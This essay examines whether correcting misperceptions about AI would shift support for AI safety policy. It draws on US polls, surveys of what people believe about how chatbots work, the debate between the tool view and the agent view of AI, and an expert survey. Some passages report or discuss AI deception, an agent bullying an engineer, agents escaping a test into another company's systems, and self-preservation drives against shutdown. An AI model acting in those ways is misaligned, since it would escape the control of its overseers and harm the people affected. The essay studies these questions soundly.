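# Does correcting public misperceptions about AI reduce opposition to AI safety policy?

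## What is the question, and how many people oppose AI safety policy?

AI safety policy means rules intended to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as mandatory testing before release, licences for developers, a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or a temporary pause in developing more powerful AI systems. In American polls, most people favour such rules and a minority opposes them. Some people who worry about advanced AI attribute the opposition to misperception, meaning a belief that contradicts well-established fact. In their view, opponents mistake AI systems for ordinary programs, which do only what someone wrote into them and which anyone can switch off, and would support the rules if they learned how the technology works.

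Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors, gives a version of this account in the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. He holds that governments and the public disregard AI safety because of a few "comforting myths", such as the idea that today's systems are not very clever and so are easy to control. According to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues instead that people who fear an all-powerful AI misunderstand how AI works. Better information should raise support for safety policy if Salmon is right and lower it if Mueller is right.

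For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans a sentence from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In response, 342 people disagreed and explained why in their own words. By David Moss and a colleague's count, 8.8% of them said that AI would stay under human control, and 5% said that AI was not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm. One respondent could not see why nobody would just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI. Moss thought that many such answers rested on factual confusion, and asked whether debunking it would reduce opposition or whether the views were "more deep-seated".

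The 8.8% amounts to only about 30 of 342 people. Far more respondents said that other problems mattered more (36%), that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) or that AI was not a threat yet (21.6%). Moss adds that people may make up their reasons after the fact, and might keep objecting even if someone answered those reasons. The CAIS sentence is also not a policy, so a person can find its comparison with nuclear war silly and still want companies to test their models.

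### Three links

The claim that correction reduces opposition holds only if three things are true of the same person:

- The person holds a false belief about AI.
- Information corrects that belief.
- The corrected belief changes the person's view of a policy.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Someone who opposes a pause because China might overtake the United States may have no false beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks unplugging any AI would stop it may read a correction and not believe it. Someone else may fully accept the correction but still oppose licensing because they do not trust the government to run it.

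The effect of correcting a false belief shrinks at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all opponents hold the false belief, information corrects it in half of those, and half of those corrected change sides. Then one opponent in eight changes sides, which would reduce opposition from 16% of the public to 14%. The same calculation applies to supporters who hold a false belief that frightens them, and those who change sides would cancel some or all of the gain.

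*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews economics experiments that give people information, and gives advice on how to measure beliefs, design the information and then measure whether beliefs changed. A researcher who doesn't measure beliefs and finds no change in policy views can't tell whether respondents rejected the information or accepted it but saw no reason to think differently about the policy.

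### How a survey experiment works

Researchers usually study this question with survey experiments, which randomly assign what each respondent reads or sees before answering. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, explains that because the groups are randomly assigned, a difference between their answers reflects the difference in what they read or saw, plus random noise.

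Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 adults. Half of them, picked at random, read a paragraph on why developers cannot fully predict what an AI model will do. The other half, called the control group, read a paragraph about gardening for comparison. Everyone then answers the same question about a pause. If 67% of the control group and 71% of the people who read about AI favour it, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. With 500 people in each group, however, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 6 points, so the researcher cannot rule out that the paragraph about AI had no effect. She would need roughly 2,000 people per group to detect a 4-point effect reliably.

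The example also has a ceiling effect, which limits how far support can rise when most people already support a policy. The paragraph can persuade only the 33% who do not yet favour a pause. If 86% already supported the policy, support could rise by at most 14 points, and a text that persuaded a quarter of the remaining people would raise it by less than 4 points.

A demand effect is a shift in responses that occurs because respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who reads about unpredictable AI and is then asked about a pause may guess which answer the researcher wants and give it. The worry is fair, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. *Demand effects in survey experiments* draws on studies that repeated five earlier designs with over 12,000 participants, and argues that online survey experiments are robust to the problem. In *How Serious Are Experimenter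 Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also review later evidence and conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

Two other weaknesses probably matter more here. Respondents may have seen the information before the survey, including those in the control group, which would shrink the measured effect towards zero. People may also act differently outside a survey. EGAP cites work on Brazil in which information about corruption affected support for incumbents very differently in a survey experiment than in the field.

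### How many people are opposed

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) is the most direct measurement of opposition to a pause. Verasight, a polling company that sponsored the survey itself, told respondents that some experts had proposed "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked whether they supported or opposed it. Only 5% were strongly opposed, while 36% were strongly in favour. Mentioning experts and promising that the pause would end may have increased support a little.

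*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has the best sample, drawn from a panel that recruits members by random selection. The centre asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The question covers regulation in general, which could mean rules on fake videos or rules on extinction risk. Fox News (2026), whose polls are directed jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, asked registered voters whether regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. In the same poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

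The fourth poll, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), comes closest to AI safety policy itself. Respondents from opt-in online panels chose between two approaches. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers of advanced AI would have to adopt safety measures and security standards, including guardrails against bioweapons and AI "evading human control". Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and producers would face no additional rules.

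| Poll and what counts as support | Fielded | Sample (US) | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight: a pause | July 30–Aug 4, 2025 | 1,509 adults | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | Feb 17–Mar 20, 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | 65% | 8% (too much); 26% (about right) | 1% |
| Fox News: public interest before innovation | May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 80% | 19% | not reported |
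| AI Policy Institute: guardrails over no regulation | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 78% | 8% | 14% |

The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it has a stake in the matter because it also advocates for action. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) includes a statement that voters "want lawmakers to act". The Future of Life Institute campaigns more openly, for binding limits on advanced AI. In its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 12% opposed strong regulation. Respondents had first read short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI". Two months earlier, Verasight, which does not campaign on the issue, found support for a pause 3 points higher, which is some evidence that the Future of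 Life Institute did not inflate its figure.

The two polls of voters in the table may overstate support among adults at large, because Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found voters more in favour of regulating AI than non-voters. All these polls are American, and Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn against applying such results to other countries. People in China and India, for instance, are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Polls fielded after the AI incidents of summer 2026 should be considered separately.

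### What the wording does

The AI Policy Institute asked survey respondents about a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, 17% chose no regulation and the rest were unsure, but when the alternative was guardrails, only 21% chose the ban and 66% preferred guardrails. The institute itself interprets the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition. The 66% should not be counted as opponents of safety policy, because guardrails are also a safety policy.

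The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes the complete questions, which allow a similar comparison for milder measures. When the question included critics' argument that government testing of advanced models for national-security risks would give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American development, 59% supported the testing and 23% opposed it. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78% and opposition from 8% to 24%.

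Statements without a counterargument drew even more agreement, with 86% agreeing that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" and 6% disagreeing. That figure is weaker evidence about the misperception claim than it seems, because a person who believes that people can always switch AI off has no reason to object to a guaranteed switch. Another item combined the factual claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a demand that Congress address it, so the 84% who agreed may have agreed with either part.

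Opponents of strict rules most often invoke China, so pollsters have put that trade-off to voters too. The results vary a good deal:

- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to managing risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 by the polling firm Change Research. A majority wanted stricter rules even if the lead in AI might go to China.
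- Napolitan News Service (2026) published a poll of 1,000 registered voters from March 2026 that asked which was the bigger risk. 43% named "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation". 33% named "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader".

The margin was 60 points in the Fox News poll and 10 in the other. Fox News used the word "careful", which few people want to vote against, while the other poll called the rules "strict" and stated what would be lost. The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap. To measure how much it explains, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of one sample. The 33% still deserve attention. Their stated worry is about geopolitics, which a lesson on how AI systems work does not address.

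Respondents also have to decide what "AI" refers to. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had pictured. Most had pictured chatbots such as ChatGPT, while others had pictured virtual assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Of those who reasoned only from effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Of those who also considered society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that the frame, individual or social, determines the answer. That conclusion is too strong because respondents were not randomly assigned a frame, and people who already dislike AI may be more likely to cite social reasons. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found that 55% of Americans expected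 AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, so people can view AI negatively even when they are thinking about its effects on themselves.

A pollster's definition of AI may also bias answers. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* discusses an early survey that defined AI partly as "computers being able to think for themselves" and got unusually negative opinions, possibly because the definition was alarming. The problem is serious for questions about safety policy, because the policies concern systems more powerful than any the respondent has used, and someone asked about a pause may be picturing the program that drafts their emails.

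### Opposition, indecision and indifference

In the Verasight poll, about as many people were undecided (17%) as opposed (16%). Undecided people don't show up in the results when pollsters press for a choice. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done enough, but 33% of the same sample were unsure whether federal or state government should take the lead. Some of the 26% who answered "about the right amount" may have had no firm view.

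Opposition to regulation also does not correlate closely with optimism about AI. In the full results, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 4% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country said that the government had regulated it too much, compared with 12% of those who expected a very negative impact. The first group had only 84 members, so the gap may be noise, but it does not support the idea that opponents are mainly people who think AI is harmless.

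If opponents of a pause gave the same reasons as the people who rejected the CAIS statement, at most 14% of them would mention human control or AI's incapacity. Opponents make up 16% of the public, so this is roughly 2% of the public. The true share with such beliefs is surely higher, because people do not list every belief they hold in a brief explanation and the two groups of objectors are not the same. But to reduce opposition much, a correction campaign would have to reach many more people with these beliefs than mentioned them to Rethink Priorities, or work mainly on the undecided.

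Another obstacle is that voters can believe AI is dangerous and still give it low priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. "Don't care" is unfair, since voters could pick only two issues and may have more immediate worries, such as paying rent. But the voters who think extinction is likely already accept the danger, in a stronger form than many researchers would, so they have no belief that AI is harmless to correct.

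The opponents with the most power over policy are in politics and industry. Swartz reports that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. In industry, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attacks efforts to slow AI progress and objects to organisations that poll the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. These arguments may be flawed, but they do not depend on mistaking AI for an ordinary program.

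Some advocates think that information would still sway politicians. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, an essay by someone who had lobbied congressional offices in Washington, predicts that enough politicians would act if they learned that building superintelligence carries a risk of extinction and knew that their constituents would back them. AI Impacts had concluded from favourable polls that getting people to care enough about AI to act was not the main challenge. The 6% in The Argument's poll makes that doubtful, because a politician who defies a large majority on AI loses few votes if that majority votes on other issues.

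## What do people believe about how AI works, and which beliefs are mistaken?

Americans have plenty of false beliefs about chatbots that information could correct. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 points, and published the full dataset. The education scholar Punya Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed it. Respondents had to say what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt:

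- 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% said that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned. This is the correct answer.
- 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said that a person in the background writes each answer.

The four answers add up to 100%, so respondents who didn't know probably had to guess. If everyone had guessed at random, about 25% would have chosen the correct answer, just below the 28% who did. But the wrong answers were far from random, since more than seven times as many people chose the database as the hidden writer. A database is a sensible guess for someone who has long used search engines. Experience with chatbots made no visible difference, as 27% of regular users chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database.

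Respondents knew a little more about how AI learns to write. While 39% correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers wrote rules for how to write, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users and college graduates did do better on this question. Only 51% understood that AI can make things up. Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up verified facts will trust them too much. This worry is about everyday errors, and someone could learn to double-check a chatbot's facts without changing their view about a pause.

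These false beliefs are too common to explain opposition by themselves. In the Searchlight survey, 66% of respondents chose either the database or the script. In Verasight's poll from the same summer, 67% supported a pause and 16% opposed it. If both samples represent the public, at least half of Americans (66 minus 16) held one of the two beliefs and did not oppose a pause, and at least a third (66 plus 67 minus 100) held one and supported it. The beliefs could still make opposition more likely, but testing that would require asking the same people both questions.

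In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults to name the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About three in ten named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction such as "The Terminator", 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. These answers don't reveal mistaken beliefs, since someone can think of ChatGPT first and hold any theory of how it works. They are consistent with Second Raven's finding that people most often picture chatbots. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, but the Searchlight survey's results for regular users give little reason to think that familiarity alone teaches people how chatbots produce their answers.

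### How a language model produces text

The text of a chatbot comes from a language model, a program that does a fixed kind of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, and developers train the model roughly as follows:

1. They gather an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A training program feeds the model a passage without its next token, and the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
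3. The program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, so a probability of 5% gives an error of about 3.0, and a probability of 50% an error of about 0.7.
4. The program changes each parameter very slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.
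5. Developers then train the model further on answers that people have written or rated, and on tasks such as coding problems whose solutions a computer can check. This makes answers that score well more probable.

When someone types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Suppose the reply so far is "The capital of Australia is", and a poor model gives "Canberra" 80%, "Sydney" 15% and everything else 5%. The software will pick "Sydney" in about one reply out of seven, and that sentence will be worded as confidently as the correct one.

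A language model doesn't search a list of stored answers, so the belief that it works like a database is false. It can reply fluently to a question nobody has ever asked, or cite a book that doesn't exist, where a database would return nothing. The belief that it follows a script is false for the same reason, since nobody could have written replies to all those questions in advance.

Both beliefs have some basis in experience. Models can reproduce word for word passages that appeared often in their training text, and older customer-service bots followed scripts. Many chatbots can also search the web. When they do, other software fetches pages and adds their contents to the model's input. The model still generates the reply token by token, and it sometimes misreports what the pages contain. So someone who has watched a chatbot search the web and says that it looks things up is less wrong than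 the survey makes them appear.

The survey's correct answer, that a chatbot is "guessing what words should come next," is also incomplete. It describes how the chatbot produces text but leaves out what that text can do. If a developer connects a model to software that executes its output as commands, the predicted words can delete files or send messages. Someone who gives up a false belief after learning that a chatbot "only" predicts words might then mistakenly infer that it is harmless.

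### "It only does what it was programmed to do"

The common remark that AI only does what it is programmed to do is true of the arithmetic but misleading about behaviour. Engineers wrote the code that multiplies the numbers, and the computer runs it as written. But training set the model's billions of parameters, and no engineer can read through them and work out what the model will produce in every new situation. A programmer can look for the faulty line in an ordinary program and rewrite it, whereas developers usually have to correct a language model by training it further or adding filters, then testing whether the misbehaviour has stopped.

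People who regard AI as a controllable tool also accept that it learns from examples and can behave in ways nobody intended. The best-known defence of their position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay explains that machine learning requires training examples instead of having programmers devise the logic for each new task. It also describes two cases of unintended behaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot "went off the rails" in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. In a boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle one area and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The programmers' scoring rule rewarded this behaviour, though none of them wanted it.

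Some people may instead mean by the remark that developers are responsible for what their systems do. That claim is reasonable, because developers choose a model's training text, scoring and uses, but it doesn't imply that they can predict the model's behaviour.

### Which beliefs are errors and which are disputes?

A belief about how current AI systems work is clearly mistaken if an engineer could refute it by describing such a system. Forecasts can't be refuted this way, nor can claims that depend on what a word such as "goal" means. The table applies this test to some common beliefs.

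| Belief | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database | Error | The model computes each reply from its parameters |
| A chatbot follows a script of prewritten responses | Error | Nobody wrote the replies in advance |
| Programmers wrote the rules by which AI writes | Error | Training set the parameters |
| Developers can switch off every copy of their models | Error, where they have published the parameters | Other people may have downloaded copies |
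| AI will never have goals of its own | Dispute | It depends on future systems and on the meaning of "goal" |
| People can always switch AI off | Dispute | It depends on future systems and on how people manage them |

The two disputed beliefs make up most of the tool view, the belief that AI systems are and will remain instruments without goals of their own, which people can always control. The opposite belief, the agent view, is that advanced AI systems will pursue goals and may resist control. Experts disagree about the tool view, so a layperson who holds it is not mistaken in the same way as someone who believes in the database.

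The word "goal" causes much of the confusion. Developers already sell AI agents, which are programs that take many steps towards an objective a person gives them. These agents have goals in the limited sense that their actions push towards an outcome. People disagree about whether future systems will push towards outcomes that nobody gave them, or keep going when people try to stop them.

### The case that people can keep control

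Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they deny that a capable system must become a powerful one. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, would require the system to acquire enough power to cause a catastrophe, and they think people can prevent this. They propose ordinary engineering methods, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a safety threshold, and giving each program access only to what it needs.

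In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody would give such a system that much authority. If a robot sent to buy paperclips broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Businesses also have reason to avoid AI they can't control, because it makes costly errors.

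The obvious weakness of this argument is that a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI itself to help detect it. Whether this is enough depends on how reliably tests can predict behaviour when the stakes are higher and the system has more opportunities to misbehave, which they don't claim to know. They call catastrophic misbehaviour a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also write that their essay states a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they doubt evidence will ever reconcile the two camps, which is a good reason to call the tool view a disputed judgement.

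### The case that fear of autonomous AI is the misconception

Milton Mueller argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that predictions of AI-caused extinction rest on fallacies. One is the idea that a machine can have a general intelligence like a human being's. Another is anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to things that are not human. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, and the paper's subtitle calls the idea an illusion. Mueller directs the Internet Governance Project, whose *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarises an earlier version of the paper.

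A later Internet Governance Project post applies the argument to a *Wall Street Journal* report that an AI agent "bullied" an engineer in Denver after he rejected code it had submitted to an open-source project. The post asks whether a person had told the agent to submit code, publish blog posts or react angrily to rejection. It claims that apparent autonomy in laboratory studies also disappears once the training and instructions are known, because the experimenters gave the model conflicting objectives and looked for alarming results. It adds that the misbehaviour often occurs in only 3%, 10% or 20% of tests.

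The complaint about selection is fair. Researchers who search for frightening behaviour and publish what they find will make it look more common than it is, and readers need the model's exact instructions to judge the behaviour. But the low percentages are less reassuring than the post suggests, because a behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs would occur 30,000 times in a million runs, and companies run popular models far more often than that. People also give models conflicting objectives in ordinary use, for example when an employee tells an assistant to finish a job today and to follow a procedure that takes a week.

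Mueller's argument implies that the public overestimates AI's autonomy, and some people probably do. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 Americans. 37% thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% thought it did not, and 16% were unsure. With so few respondents, the gap between the two larger groups could be due to chance, and it is unclear what people meant by "intentions". Still, the figures make it hard to argue that the public's only mistake is to think AI is an ordinary program. It is also hard to blame films for the fear of AI, because only 8% of Pew's respondents thought first of robots or science fiction, although films can influence people who think first of ChatGPT.

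### The reply of those who expect loss of control

Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up Britain's government institute for AI risks, considers large language models and other fast-advancing AI an underappreciated threat to civilisation.

People who share this view reply to the charge of anthropomorphism that they aren't assuming AI has human traits. Being switched off makes almost any objective harder to achieve. Training that rewards only success may therefore also reward behaviour that prevents interruption, much as the scoring rule in the boat game rewarded going in circles. The system only has to be good at finding ways to reach an objective, which is what developers are trying to build, and doesn't have to be conscious, angry or afraid of death.

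They also doubt that an off switch would always work. Someone has to notice the problem, have access to every computer on which the system runs, and be willing to accept the disruption from stopping it, which could be enormous if hospitals or banks depended on it. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, simulated a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. The simulation cannot show how likely such an emergency is, because the organisers wrote it into the scenario.

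Both camps can see the same event as proof of their view. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) describes this as an early case of AI that had "gone rogue" without any human's knowledge or approval. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, the former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf calls that a convenient story for OpenAI, which in her view neglected basic engineering that would have prevented the break-in.

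The two accounts are compatible, because careless people can build a system that does something none of them approved. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* takes roughly this position. It accepts that agents increasingly act in ways their operators never scripted, but attributes the risk to the permissions people grant them rather than to any independent intentions. Mueller and Krueger could both accept that description of today's agents, but they would still disagree about whether careful engineering and tight permissions will restrain much more capable ones.

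### Which way should correction move support?

Correcting misperceptions should raise support for a pause if the agent view is right and lower it if the tool view is right. In an invented example, 40% of the public hold the agent view, 40% hold the tool view and 20% hold neither. If 80% of the first group, 50% of the second and 65% of the third support a pause, overall support is 65%. If belief alone explains the differences between the groups, support would rise to 80% if everyone were persuaded of the agent view and fall to 50% if everyone were persuaded of the tool view.

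The change would also depend on the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building powerful AI and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they think such rules concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. But they favour transparency requirements, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Internet Governance Project wants researchers to study who should pay when software causes harm. Someone who came to agree with these critics might stop supporting a pause but still support several milder rules. By contrast, Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who expects humans to lose control of AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments must fully halt the development of superintelligence, according to openparliament.ca.

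People who don't fear autonomous machines can also want strict rules, because people can misuse a tool that works perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the writer Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Thompson agrees with them that AI's effects on jobs have so far been normal, but he favours restrictions on what companies may release because of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They answer that restrictions would delay these risks by a few months at most, because rivals and open-weight models soon catch up, and that governments should work on stronger defences instead. Correcting a false belief about machine intentions would not settle this disagreement.

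Seeing AI as something new doesn't always lead people to support slowing it down, either. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens rejects the comparison with earlier technologies and concludes that the West must keep control of AI's direction and must not slow its own defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

Correcting a plain error could make people more or less worried about AI. Someone who learns that chatbots don't follow prewritten scripts may worry more, because nobody checked the replies in advance, or less, because word prediction sounds trivial. Whether AI will resist being switched off is disputed, so an experimenter who tells respondents that it will, or that it never could, is arguing for one side rather than correcting a misperception. Any change in respondents' policy views then measures how persuasive the argument was.

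## Do people who see AI as a controllable tool support safety policy less?

People who see AI as a controllable tool probably do support safety policy less, but the evidence is indirect. The survey that best measured this view included no policy questions, and the surveys that included them measured the view only roughly, through questions about trust and risk.

### Two views among AI experts

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About 10% responded. People who already cared about AI safety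 had more reason to reply, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections to AI safety that came up in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

| Statement, slightly shortened | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
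|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
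| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed that AIs will be tools and that we can always turn them off also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". The opposite cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the belief that AIs will have self-preservation drives with the belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

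Field found the clusters by looking for pairs of statements with a correlation of at least 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This shows that certain answers go together, but not that experts fall into two camps. The same correlations would appear if most experts stood near the middle of a single scale from relaxed to worried. Some respondents also combined the two views. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 37% thought AIs will be tools, at least 14% thought both.

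None of the survey's questions concerned regulation. The closest one was about when people should build AGI, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. This large gap fits the idea that people who trust that AIs can be turned off see less need to slow down. But an expert who hopes that AGI comes late may still oppose a law against building it.

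The safety researchers stand out in the table, but there were only seven or eight of them. According to the paper, they made up 9.3% of 111 respondents, which would be 10.3 people. The percentages for all four occupations instead fit a total of 86: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The averages in the safety researchers' column are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that seven of them rated the statements. Those seven clearly distrusted the off switch, but most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so they can't represent the whole profession.

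### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Respondents also said how well they knew several concepts from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, when at least 37% had. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or a fair amount, and 63% had never heard of it or had "only heard" of it. A table lists that 63% as unfamiliar with the concept. The remaining 16% or so must have known a little.

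The experts who knew these concepts were more concerned. Of the 26 who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, about 4 (15%) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap in a single comparison, but nine statements and four safety concepts allow 36 comparisons. The seven safety researchers don't account for the whole gap. Even if all of them were among the 26, the share among the other 19 would be only about 21%.

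The evidence on instrumental convergence is weaker. Of those who knew the concept, 29% thought future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. The smaller group had only about 23 people, so chance could easily produce that gap. The correlation between knowing the concept and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

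Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but the survey also contains evidence of real disagreement. Only 27% thought that existing methods can produce AGI. An expert who thinks they can't has little reason to study how to control AGI, and learning about instrumental convergence would not change that expert's mind about the methods. People can also expect self-preservation drives without knowing the concept. Since 51% expected these drives and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, at least 14% were in both groups.

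### The reading experiment

Field also tested whether reading about AI risk changes experts' minds. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. The passages were:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarising the fear that advanced AI will not do what people want
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an influential warning that focuses on other technologies
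- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid scenario of AI progress in the near future
- a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious uses of AI, which does not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison.

Afterwards, respondents agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them. The changes were too small to rule out chance. Readers liked Russell's passage best, but Field found no significant differences between the effects of the four passages.

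Field sees this resistance as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews, and suggests that people may be defensive. The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage, so a passage would probably have had to move opinion by more than half a point on the five-point scale for the experiment to detect the change reliably. The experiment would probably have missed a shift of a quarter of a point, which would be respectable for a text that takes less than five minutes to read. Respondents also rated the same statements twice in one sitting, and some may have wanted to appear consistent.

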